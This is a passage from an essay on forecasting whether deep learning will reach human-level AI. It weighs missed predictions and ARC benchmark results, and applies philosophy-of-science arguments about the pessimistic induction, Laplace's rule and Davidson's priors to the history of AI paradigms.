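By the end of 2025, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was giving hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week in several American cities. Tesla started a small taxi service in Austin that June, at first with an employee on board. Most cars on sale still need an attentive driver. Brin's prediction came true three years late, and Musk's million robotaxis are running much later.

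The table includes the last forecast, Altman's, because Marcus made fun of it in his essay. Millions of people now ask language models about contracts and symptoms. Nobody can score Altman's claim that the programs "can think," and whether their advice is good enough to rely on is a separate question.

All five forecasts included a date, and a missed date is weak evidence about whether a method will ever work, as Simon's chess prediction showed. Waymo's cars depend heavily on deep learning, along with laser sensors and detailed maps. Dates are still a fair test of judgment, and by that test the optimists here did no better than the critics.

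### Three kinds of stall claim

The predictions that did worst were that a system would not do a specific task. LeCun's table, Marcus's abstract ideas and Chollet's unfamiliar games are examples, and all those settled so far have gone against the critic. This is partly because a specific task gives developers a target. A more general reason is that critics tend to infer a system's limits from how they think it works, and nobody understands these networks well enough to do that safely. LeCun, for example, reasoned that a fact missing from books must be missing from the model.

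"It will not do X reliably" has held up far better. Marcus warned in 2022 that a single error can be fatal in medicine or driving, and that networks fail on cases unlike their training examples. One example was a Tesla that did not recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of a road. Simple arithmetic explains why a demonstration can come so long before a dependable product. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. It completes the job with probability

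0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To finish a task of about 100 steps nine times out of ten, a system needs to be right about 99.9 percent of the time at each step, which means making a tenth as many mistakes as a system that is right 99 percent of the time. Hinton and Musk both seem to have underestimated the work needed to reach that reliability. But a critic's claim that a system is unreliable is worth scoring only if the critic specifies the task and the level of reliability required. Waymo's cars are reliable enough to carry passengers in Phoenix, but a critic who means every road in all weather can go on being right for a long time.

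Claims of the form "it will do X, but not in the right way" are the hardest to test. *ARC-AGI-3* makes one about the two earlier versions of the benchmark. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers, and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this until it has covered millions of puzzles. The hidden tasks then contain little that is new to the model. As evidence, the paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although nobody had told it what the numbers meant or mentioned ARC. That is good evidence that ARC tasks were in the training data, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from them.

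The claim that models passed the puzzles "not in the right way" can be tested if it implies that they will fail elsewhere. If they had passed only through dense practice, they should have done badly on a new kind of task. They did in March 2026, but no longer did by September. A critic can say that companies had since practised on similar games, and Chollet had warned that they might. Testing that explanation would require another new kind of task, and ARC Prize plans one for early 2027 to measure whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Introducing new tests is fair as long as critics say beforehand what a pass would mean, because otherwise their objection only describes how they feel about the result.

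### Did the additions concede the point?

Critics can reply that the systems that passed these tests were not the ones they had criticised. In 2022 Marcus was asking for hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit symbol manipulation. Since then developers have added search, tools and reinforcement learning. In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argued that these models did better when they could write and run code, which is symbolic.

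Results on ARC give him some support. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 percent on the second version's public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model write and test programs that transform the grids, and another stage inspects and revises the answers. For the games, the agents keep files of rules they have confirmed and ideas they have ruled out. Frieder credits the result to many such choices rather than any single component. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents a program with no neural network that scored 13.33 percent on the second version's public puzzles, for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard, more than either scored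 alone.

Most of these additions came from more deep learning, which counts against Marcus's argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, all of which adjust the weights of a network. A reasoning model's search is mostly text that the network has learned to write. ARC Prize noticed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for keeping track of them. This looks a lot like the symbol manipulation that Newell and Simon worked on, and even like a small world model, but no programmer supplied the symbols.

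How far this supports the critics depends on whose view they were disputing. Anyone who thought in 2022 that predicting more text with a bigger network would be enough was wrong about ARC, and Marcus and Chollet were right to say so. Their argument is much weaker against deep learning as a whole. If we classify a system by the part that solves most of the problem, Frieder's is a deep learning system with some useful software around it, because the language model generates the programs. Case and Danger themselves say they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

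Marcus's 2018 statement that deep learning needs other techniques can still be read as consistent with all this, because a code interpreter is another technique. But many people who believe in deep learning would accept the statement on those terms. His 2022 essay made a stronger prediction, that deep learning would prove to be "only a tiny part of what we need to build" for AI that people can trust. People still can't trust AI in some areas, but it is already hard to defend the claim that deep learning is only a tiny part of what is needed.

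## Does the replacement of past methods show that the present one will be replaced?

Critics who predicted that deep learning would never do a particular thing have mostly been wrong so far. The pessimistic induction avoids that risk because it makes no claim about how neural networks work. Its evidence is that the field moved on from each of AI's earlier leading methods without reaching human-level AI.

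Richbourg (2018), in *'It's Either a Panda or a Gibbon'*, quoted Simon's 1958 claim that "intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of human beings" and asked whether it could have been made last week. A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses drew parallels between what deep networks need to succeed and what earlier AI technologies, since "largely retired", had needed. In October 2022, *Ten Years after ImageNet* asked whether a new AI winter was due after nearly ten years of hype, and suggested that generalising in changing conditions might require a new paradigm. ChatGPT came out the next month, and a boom followed instead. The boom can't refute the argument that current methods will be replaced, because that argument doesn't say when.

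Philosophers have argued for more than a century about the same inference applied to scientific theories. Several of their objections to it also hold for AI, though some don't.

### Hesse's principle and Laudan's list

Tolstoy made this argument about science in 1893, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. He thought later generations would regard some of the science of his day as his contemporaries regarded medieval scholasticism. The only way to avoid that conclusion was to suppose that his own century was an exception, and he thought nobody had a right to suppose that.

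In 1976 the philosopher Mary Hesse called this the principle of no privilege. It holds that current theories are "as much subject to radical conceptual change as past theories". She used it in an argument with a strong conclusion:

1. Theories from different periods give conflicting answers to the question of what the world is made of.
2. Conflicting answers cannot all be true.
3. Today's answer has no privilege over the others, so it is false too.

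*A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) gives the best-known evidence. It lists twelve theories that worked well in their day but were about things scientists no longer believe in. For example, scientists once thought that burning objects gave off phlogiston, that a fluid called caloric made things hot, and that the ether carried light. Laudan suggested that for every successful past theory about something real, one could probably find half a dozen successful ones that were not.

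The ratio of six to one is a guess, as "I daresay" suggests. A proper count would be hard to make because there is no agreement on what counts as one theory. Laudan's list, for example, has separate entries for the optical ether and the electromagnetic ether. Counting failures in AI raises the same difficulty, since symbolic AI and expert systems could be counted as one failure or two.

### Two conclusions from one list

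People draw two conclusions from such a list. The stronger is that current theories are probably false, and the weaker is that a theory's success is not good evidence that it is true. Laudan mainly argued for the weaker one, against philosophers who said that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. If physicists could make good predictions using an ether that doesn't exist, a theory can succeed without being true.

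For AI, the stronger conclusion is that deep learning will not reach human level, and the weaker one is that its impressive results do not show that it will.

The modest conclusion is easier to defend in AI than in science. A scientific theory's predictions follow from its claims about the world, so a correct prediction is at least some test of the theory. An AI method's early successes play the same part in the argument, but they are a much weaker test of whether the method is sufficient for human-level AI. MYCIN prescribed drugs as well as specialists did, and R1 configured computers profitably, but we can explain both results without supposing that if-then rules could reach human-level AI. An insufficient method's success at hundreds of unrelated tasks would be more surprising, so the modest conclusion gets weaker as a method's successes become more varied.

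Laudan also pointed out that some theories that were broadly right failed for a long time. Most chemists gave up on atoms in the eighteenth century. The theory that continents move was unsuccessful for about thirty years, and geologists accepted it in the 1960s only after major changes. Neural networks have a similar history. If success is poor evidence about whether a method is sufficient, so is failure, and a few of AI's discarded methods may have deserved more time.

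### Why a sufficient method is not like a true theory

Hesse's argument depends on theories conflicting with each other. If burning releases phlogiston, it isn't a reaction with oxygen. Methods don't conflict in this way, since two of them can solve the same problem. Airships and aeroplanes can both cross the Atlantic, and the success of aeroplanes didn't show that airships couldn't make the crossing.

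Replacing deep learning would not show that it was insufficient. If somebody found a method that reached human-level performance with a thousandth of the electricity, developers would switch to it and might never learn whether deep learning could have reached that level too. Deep learning could also be insufficient and still lead the field for another fifty years if nobody finds anything better.

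A method that falls short of human-level AI can be permanently useful, and it has failed only by the standard of people who promised that level. Engineers still build bridges with Newton's physics, which is only approximately correct, and mathematicians check proofs with symbolic programs that will never hold a conversation.

The argument is on firmer ground in AI than in science in one respect, because we can identify a past method's failures without assuming that the current method works. Pessimists about science judge old theories by new ones, so they need a more roundabout argument. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* sets out a version that starts by assuming that most current theories are true. Past theories must then be false, because they differ from current ones, and by induction the current ones are probably false too, which contradicts the starting assumption. In AI,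 we can see that Cyc never acquired most of its knowledge by reading, whatever we think of deep learning. It is harder to show that Cyc never could have, which matters because a claim that a method is sufficient is about what the method could do.

### Lewis's reply: false theories may just be common

Peter Lewis replied to Laudan in 2001 that a long list of successful but false theories does not make success a bad test of truth. The list may be long just because there are so many false theories. Suppose that 1 in 50 of 1,000 past theories is true, that every true theory is successful, and that 5 percent of the false ones are successful by luck.

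| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 20 | 49 | 69 |
| Unsuccessful | 0 | 931 | 931 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The probability that a successful theory is true is

20 ÷ 69 ≈ 0.29.

These figures are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration of Lewis's point. About 71 percent of the successful theories are false, but success is still informative because it raises the probability that a theory is true from 2 percent to 29 percent, and a lack of success reduces it to zero. The 29 percent is low because the base rate, the share of all theories that are true, is low. If half of all theories were true, 500 true theories and 25 false ones would pass the same test, and a successful theory would be true about 95 percent of the time.

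Wray (2011), in *Success and truth in the realism/anti-realism debate*, explains that Lewis chose his figures to match Laudan's ratio of six successful false theories for each successful true one. In Lewis's example, 1 theory in 25 is true, and the test is wrong about a fifth of the true theories and a fifth of the false ones. Out of 125 theories, 4 of the 5 true ones and 24 of the 120 false ones succeed.

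Wray accepts Lewis's arithmetic but doesn't think it helps anyone who wants to believe current theories. That belief requires most successful theories to be true, and in Lewis's example only one in seven is. Even if one theory in ten were true and the test were wrong only a tenth of the time, half of the successful theories would be false. Lewis shows that success can be useful evidence despite Laudan's list, but Wray is also right that a successful theory can still be more likely false than true.

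For AI methods, the base rate is the share that could reach human level, which nobody knows. Lewis's reply still shows that past failures do not make early success meaningless. But the example works as well as it does because only 5 percent of the false theories in it succeed. Impressive early results have been far more common than that among AI's leading methods, because methods come to lead the field by producing them. Such results are therefore a weak test of a method. A much better test is whether it does well at most of what people try it on, which symbolic AI and expert systems did not.

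### Mizrahi's random samples

Laudan picked theories because they were successful and false, so his list cannot show how common such theories are. In 2013 Moti Mizrahi tried to find out by collecting 124 mentions of theories from various sources and picking 40 at random. Scientists accept 72 percent of these, have abandoned 15 percent and are still debating 12 percent. Wray called the sample preliminary, so Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, drew another sample, of things that scientists have posited in their theories. He drew it from 1,046 entries in two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science. Of the 40 entries he drew, 32 were accepted, 5 were debated and 3 were abandoned: the ether, absolute space and epigenesis.

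Random sampling is better than picking examples, but the sample inherits any bias in its source. A dictionary of chemistry exists mainly to explain today's chemistry, so it leaves out most of the theories that chemists have dropped. A worse problem is that these samples count a theory as a survivor if scientists accept it now, while the pessimist asks whether they will go on accepting it. Someone who sampled a chemistry dictionary in 1780 would have counted phlogiston as a survivor.

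A random sample of methods from a current machine learning textbook would have the same flaws. Sampling is also less necessary in AI, because so few methods have led the field that anyone can list them all. A pessimist about AI therefore can't easily be accused of picking convenient cases, as Laudan was, but the pessimist's argument is weakened by having so few cases to rest on.

### Fahrbach and the growth of science

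Laudan's examples are also old. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, points out that the number of scientific papers published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. With steady doubling, the share of all scientific work that belongs to the last n doublings is

1 − 1/2ⁿ.

If the total amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, it has quadrupled in the last 40, so 75 percent of it was done in that time. Fahrbach calculated in 2009 that at least 95 percent of all scientific work dated from after 1915 and at least 80 percent from after 1950. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list during the first 5 percent of that work.

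Since then, he argues, they have tested their best theories far more thoroughly and have overturned almost none of them. His examples include evolution, the germ theory of disease and the existence of past ice ages. The history of science is a short period of upheaval followed by a long period of stability if we measure it by work done instead of by years.

More papers do not guarantee proportionally better evidence. Florian Müller objected that basic results usually take less work than later advances, so the returns on research probably fall. Fahrbach grants that some fields still deserve pessimism. Of 49 highly cited clinical studies that had found a treatment effective, later research contradicted 16 percent and found a weaker effect for another 16 percent. It would be reasonable to expect a similar share of today's clinical findings to fail. This suggests judging a field by its own record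 instead of the record of science as a whole, and AI's record is not stable.

### Could earlier generations have said the same?

Wray replies to Fahrbach that earlier generations could have used the same argument. A scientist in 1950 could have dismissed everything before 1890 as a small and unrepresentative part of science, and a scientist in 1890 could have said the same about everything before 1830. Science was growing exponentially then too, so by Fahrbach's formula the most recent 40 years always contain 75 percent of all scientific work. Both scientists would have concluded that their theories were safe and been wrong about many of them. Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, calls it hubris to think that today's theories are immune.

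Fahrbach replies in a later paper, *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, that the scientist of 1900 could have made a similar argument, but from much weaker evidence. That scientist's mistake counts against people today only if their position is essentially the same, which is the point in dispute. Fahrbach asks readers to imagine the year 2200, when scientists have hundreds of new kinds of telescope and microscope and have sequenced the genome of every species. Hardly anyone would think that the fate of phlogiston counted against theories that had passed all those tests, but Wray's argument would apply just as it does now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on Wray's reasoning, general relativity is as likely to be rejected as Aristotle's crystalline spheres were.

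This reply defeats the claim that current theories will fall because earlier ones did, but it does not show that current theories will last. Fahrbach admits that he relies on intuition to judge how much success is enough, and he leaves out fundamental physics, where some extremely successful theories seem to contradict one another.

Wray's point has a close parallel in AI. Every new paradigm does better than the last one, or it would not have taken over, so doing better doesn't show that its methods are sufficient. In 1985 an admirer of expert systems could have argued that the General Problem Solver's failure was no guide to their future, because it had solved puzzles about moving missionaries across a river while R1 was saving a company millions of dollars. The comparison was accurate, but if-then rules were still not sufficient. A supporter of deep learning who says only that it has done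 better than its predecessors is making the same argument.

Fahrbach is also right that the size of the improvement matters, and only direct evidence can show whether deep learning's improvement is large enough. But his argument from stability does not apply well to AI. It relies on theories that have lasted through 50 to 80 years of intense testing, whereas deep learning has led AI for about 14 years. Symbolic AI led for roughly twice as long before it was replaced.

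Roush argues in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction* that a pessimist has to show that the unreliability of earlier scientists is relevant to the reliability of present ones. In AI, this means giving a reason to expect that whatever stopped one method will stop the next. Early translation programs failed largely because nobody could write down everything a translator knows, which is little reason to expect a method that learns from examples to fail. A better reason would be a habit among researchers of judging methods by demonstrations that happen to suit them, because they could carry that habit from one paradigm to the next.

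### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford proposed a different induction in 2006. Scientists usually accept a theory because it is the best one they can think of, but later scientists have repeatedly found a previously unconceived alternative that fitted the old evidence at least as well. Stanford concludes that today's theories probably have such rivals too. He is extrapolating from past limits on scientists' imagination, so better evidence for the accepted theory doesn't fully answer his argument.

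Newell and Simon made themselves vulnerable to this argument in 1975, when they counted the lack of competitors as evidence for their hypothesis. But researchers already knew about neural networks, the eventual winner, and had mostly dismissed them. Transformers fit Stanford's pattern better, because nobody in 1975 had imagined them.

The same thing may be happening now. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) argues that AI's reliance on standard tests has discouraged researchers from exploring anything except scaling. If so, good alternatives are more likely to have gone unexplored, but researchers are also less likely to take one up soon. The paper concedes that AI's progress under these conditions challenges the belief that science needs open-ended exploration.

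Even if a better method exists, Stanford's argument is weaker for AI than for science, where a rival theory that turned out to be true would make the accepted one false. If a rival method reached human level, deep learning might still be capable of reaching it too.

### The parts that survive

Philosophers known as selective realists reply to Laudan and Stanford that scientists rarely discard a whole theory. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos separate the parts of an old theory that produced its successes from the parts that weren't needed for them, and argue that the parts behind the successes usually survive. Augustin-Jean Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in the ether. Physicists dropped that ether, but his equations for reflected light reappear in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Under Newton's law of gravity, the pull of the other planets turns Mercury's orbit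 by 531 arcseconds each century. Einstein kept that result and explained the small additional turning that Newton's law could not.

Stanford objects that this is hindsight, because realists identify the working parts by looking at which parts survived, and so are bound to find that the working parts survived. Psillos answers that people can identify the working parts without knowing what comes next, as Einstein did when he set out to recover Newton's law before he had a theory to replace it. This answer is convincing in Newton's case but less clearly so in others, and critics have since offered new cases, such as the nineteenth-century theory that bad air causes disease.

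Some older AI methods have also survived, mostly those for searching and for checking things exactly. Their survival makes total replacement of deep learning seem unlikely, and a successor would probably keep trained networks in some form. If the working parts of a scientific theory survive, the theory was partly true, which supports selective realism. But the survival of part of an AI approach doesn't support the claim that the approach was sufficient. AlphaGo used search, for example, but this didn't make symbolic AI any more sufficient.

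### The optimistic induction

Many people in the history of science have also said that something could not be done. In 1823 two chemists, Jean-Louis Prevost and Jean-Baptiste Dumas, failed to isolate the substance that colours blood. They wrote that this gave them "almost the certainty that one will never be able to find it". Within about forty years other scientists had isolated and analysed the substance, haemoglobin. Charles Richet, a physiologist who later won a Nobel Prize, used the case in 1895 against people who said that science had failed. He argued that history makes it unreasonable to say that nobody will ever answer a given scientific question.

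In AI too, critics' past errors don't by themselves show that whatever critics now call a limit will give way. Dreyfus said that translation was intractable for digital computers, Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers to a perceptron would be sterile, and LeCun thought a model trained on text would never learn what happens to an object on a moving table. All of them were wrong.

This induction has much the same faults as the pessimistic induction, and its sample is even more biased than Laudan's. Events can disprove a claim that something will never happen, but they can't confirm it, so a list of settled "never" claims would contain only mistakes even if most critics were right.

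Lewis's point about base rates applies here as well. A long list of imaginary limits shows that people often propose limits that don't exist, which is a good reason to doubt the next one. It doesn't show that no limits are real, and a single real limit on an important ability is enough to make a method insufficient.

An argument like Wray's applies to critics of AI. A critic today can say that earlier critics chose superficial skills, such as chess, while current ones have found the real difficulty. Critics could have said this at almost any time since 1965, and some did. That is a good reason to be wary of the claim, but it doesn't prove that current critics are wrong, for the same reason that Wray's argument doesn't prove that current theories will be replaced.

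### One record, two inductions

Pessimists and optimists about current methods cite many of the same events. For example, after decades of disappointing work on hand-written rules, neural networks learned to translate well. A pessimist counts this as a case of a leading method reaching its limits, and an optimist counts it as a case of AI solving a problem that had long seemed too hard. The success of reasoning models on the ARC puzzles is harder to classify. If these models are a new paradigm, it is another case of an old method being replaced. But they share assumptions with deep learning, which suggests they are a development of it, and in that case deep learning has succeeded where its critics expected it to fail.

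Predicting from past replacements whether the present method will be replaced requires a reference class, the set of past cases to compare it with. Deep learning belongs to or bears on several such classes, and they support different conclusions.

| Reference class | What usually happened | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that have led AI | Another method took over before anyone reached human level | Deep learning will stop short |
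| Tasks that critics said computers could not do | Computers did them, often with a new method | AI will keep advancing, by one method or another |
| Specific tasks that critics since 2012 said neural networks could not do | Networks did those that anyone has been able to settle | Deep learning will go further than its critics expect |
| Methods that can do a wide range of unrelated intellectual tasks | There is no earlier case | Nothing |

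The first two rows are compatible. AI could go on overcoming every barrier by changing its methods each time, in which case Richet's optimism would be right about the field and Laudan's pessimism would be right about each method. Anyone who cites AI's success at chess or translation to defend deep learning in particular is therefore using the wrong reference class. The conflict is between the first row and the third, which contains mostly narrow tasks chosen by a handful of critics.

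Two people could agree about every event in this history and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about which resemblance matters. A pessimist who relies on the first row has to identify what the earlier leading methods had in common that made them stop, and show that deep learning has it too. An optimist who relies on the third has to explain why success at the tasks already settled should extend to the ones that are left. Both need facts about how deep learning works and what it can do, which the record of earlier methods doesn't contain.

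Choosing a narrower class does not avoid this. Cases that resemble deep learning more closely are better evidence, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest class, in the last row of the table, has none.

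## How much can so few cases tell us?

Pessimists about deep learning usually compare it with the methods that led AI before it. There have been only a few such methods. We can still estimate a probability from them by making some assumptions, but the result will depend mostly on those assumptions.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. The share of past days with a sunrise is 100 percent, but three sunrises would not justify certainty about a fourth. Laplace supposed that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of success on the next trial is then

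(successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2).

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains that this is the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

To apply the rule to AI, we can treat each earlier leading method as a trial and human-level AI as success. None of them got there, so the formula becomes 1 ÷ (failures + 2):

- after two failures, 1/4
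- after three failures, 1/5
- after six failures, 1/8

Failure is more likely than success in each case, but even after six failures, the next method has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding. This rule alone is not enough to show that history makes deep learning's failure almost certain.

### One failure or six?

The number of failures depends on how we divide up the history. Expert systems were a form of symbolic AI, so they may not deserve their own entry. Neural networks are harder to classify. We could count them as one method that is still being tested, which adds no failures, or as three methods (Rosenblatt's perceptrons, the networks of the 1980s and deep learning), of which the first two failed.

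| Way of counting | Failures | Chance for the next method |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems belong to symbolic AI; neural networks count once | 1 | 1/3 |
| Expert systems are separate; neural networks count once | 2 | 1/4 |
| Expert systems belong to symbolic AI; neural networks count three times | 3 | 1/5 |
| Expert systems are separate; neural networks count three times | 4 | 1/6 |
| The same, plus Bayesian networks and support vector machines | 6 | 1/8 |

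If a paradigm is a family of methods with shared assumptions, the first row is probably the best count, and it gives a sample of one. Counting neural networks three times is particularly problematic, because two of the failures are then earlier versions of the method being assessed.

The starting point matters even more than the count. With no trials at all, Laplace's formula gives 1/2, so the founders of AI should have given their very first method an even chance of reaching human level. Davidson uses a more general version of the rule in which the starting chance can be anything. If it is 1/N, and we otherwise keep Laplace's assumptions, the chance after n failures is

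1 ÷ (N + n).

Laplace's rule starts by giving each method a 1 in 2 chance of success. Someone who started at 1 in 50 instead would move to 1 in 52 after two failures and 1 in 56 after six, so the whole history of AI would barely change their estimate.

The rule also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that the failures are independent. But some of AI's failures probably shared a cause, and later methods had far faster computers, which should have improved their chances.

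### The search stops when it succeeds

People stop looking for lost keys once they find them, so every place they searched earlier didn't have them. If three drawers are empty, it doesn't follow that the fourth is empty too.

If the search for human-level AI ends with the first sufficient method, every method that led the field before it must have failed. For example, if the fifth method is the first sufficient one, four failures come before it. But each of those insufficient methods also had only failures before it, so we can't tell from the failure of deep learning's predecessors alone whether deep learning is sufficient.

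The length of the run is still informative, because a long run of failures is more likely if the problem is hard. Suppose each new method has a 1 in 2 chance if human-level AI is an easy problem and a 1 in 10 chance if it is a hard one, and that someone considers the two equally likely. The first method then has a 30 percent chance. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.5³, or 0.125, if the problem is easy and 0.9³, or 0.729, if it is hard. After seeing them, the person should believe that the problem is hard with probability

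0.729 ÷ (0.729 + 0.125) ≈ 0.85.

The fourth method then has about a 16 percent chance of success. After six failures, the next method has about an 11 percent chance. More failures could never push the estimate below 10 percent, because this person never considered that the problem might be harder than that.

The record of failed paradigms is good evidence against the early view that human-level AI was a fairly easy problem. But it lowers the chances of whatever might replace deep learning as much as it lowers deep learning's own. It therefore doesn't support a pessimist who expects the next paradigm to succeed where this one fails.

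A run of failures can raise the next attempt's chances. If your keys are certain to be in one of ten equally likely drawers, finding the first three empty raises the fourth's chance from 1/10 to 1/7. The same would apply to AI if there were only a few approaches to try and one of them had to succeed. The human brain shows that a physical system can be intelligent, but nobody knows how many approaches there are to try.

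### Adding what the method can do

Everything so far leaves out what deep learning has achieved. Bayes' theorem is the standard way to combine these achievements with a prior, the probability someone assigns before considering the evidence.

Take a low prior of 10 percent, slightly below what Laplace's rule gives after six failures. Out of 100 such methods, we would expect 10 to be sufficient and 90 not to be. Suppose that 90 percent of sufficient methods perform impressively at an early stage, which makes 9, and that 20 percent of insufficient ones do too, which makes 18. The probability that an impressive method is sufficient is then

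9 ÷ (9 + 18) = 1/3.

The 20 percent matters most here, as the share of false theories that succeed did in Lewis's example. Changing only that figure gives these results:

| Share of insufficient methods that also perform impressively | Probability that an impressive method is sufficient |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 1% | 91% |

Two people with the same prior can therefore end up at 10 percent and 91 percent without either making an arithmetic mistake.

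History is some help in choosing a row, but the choice depends on what "impressive" means. If it means early results that excited people at the time, symbolic AI, expert systems and perceptrons all qualify. Laplace's rule gives 4/5 for three out of three, and using 80 percent instead of 20 lowers the answer to 11 percent. If it means doing well at a wide range of unrelated intellectual tasks, none of the three qualifies, so the rule gives 1/5 and the answer is 33 percent.

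On this second meaning, a longer list of failures lowers the prior, but it also adds examples of insufficient methods that could not do what deep learning does. If we use Laplace's rule to estimate both the prior and the chance that an insufficient method could do these things, the two effects nearly cancel. The resulting probability is 55 percent with two failures, 53 percent with three and 51 percent with six, so how we count the failures matters much less than it seemed to.

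"About half" is not a reliable estimate, though. The 90 percent for sufficient methods is a guess, and three cases can't establish a rate. People also chose "a wide range of tasks" as the test after seeing deep learning pass it. An admirer of R1 could have chosen commercial profit in the same way, and the same calculation would have given expert systems a better than even chance of being sufficient. An insufficient method would rarely pass a good test, and deciding whether breadth is a good test takes some understanding of how methods fall short.

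### Davidson's forecast

Davidson, who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, avoided having so few cases by using years as trials instead of methods. The question was whether anyone would build AGI by the end of 2036, by whatever method. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance for the following year. The chance of 16 more failures is

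65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

which leaves 20 percent for success by 2036.

Davidson thought this was too high. By the same rule, the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99 percent.

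The general version of the rule avoids the first problem by using a lower starting chance. Davidson looked at several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Eleven scientific and technological advances took a median of 75 years. Davidson admits that such comparisons are all fairly weak, but used them to set a starting chance of 1 in 300 a year. After 64 years without AGI, the yearly chance falls to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4 percent.

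Another setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's guide to the model, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an initial estimate of 1 in 100 could fall to 1 in 200 after 100 failures if it was held loosely, or to 1 in 110 if it was held firmly.

Davidson also tried versions that defined a trial as a given percentage increase in research effort or computation. These gave higher probabilities because both were growing fast. The main estimate, which combined all the versions and allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, was about an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Other settings that Davidson found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent.

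The main objection, which Davidson also raises, is that the model leaves out all evidence of how close AI is to human level and how fast it is improving. It describes what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only once a year about the field's researchers and computers, and whether AGI had arrived. That person would not know that language models exist. The model's estimate made sense as a starting point to combine with other evidence, but it is of little use by itself in 2026 because it ignores everything AI has learned to do.

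In this model, a long run of failures can change the odds little. Sixty-four years without AGI lowered the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Within the model, anyone who put the chance of AGI by then below about 5 percent was relying mainly on an initial belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

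### What the collections of forecasts contain

Forecasts of human-level AI seem to offer a much bigger sample than the methods do. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave some indication of a date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecast was a range.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI forecasts. The first, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die, was wrong. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second, that AI is always about 20 years away, had some support. About a third of the forecasts they labelled as expert put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did a similar share of the rest. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same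 pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

That comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used to identify experts actually recorded how a forecaster had argued. A forecast went into the expert group if it rested on expert authority and into the other group if it rested on, say, a model. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were therefore in both. Both authors agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong supplied new figures:

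| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Each group contains few forecasts, but AI researchers look noticeably more cautious than people who had chosen to work on AGI. The figures do not show which group is more accurate.

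About 70 percent of the forecasts also came from three groups. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 in an edited version of the collection and attributed 5 to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to futurists who knew one another in the 1990s, and 23 to people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser counts 29 others, but the total leaves only 19.) The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had commissioned the search for forecasts, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Searchers with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, so there were many others to find.

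Other kinds of selection favour early dates. MIRI notes that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to publish a prediction. AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasts, adds in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* that people are less likely to see "no AI by 2029" as a prediction than "AI by 2029". For example, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2029. The collection listed only Kurzweil's side as a prediction.

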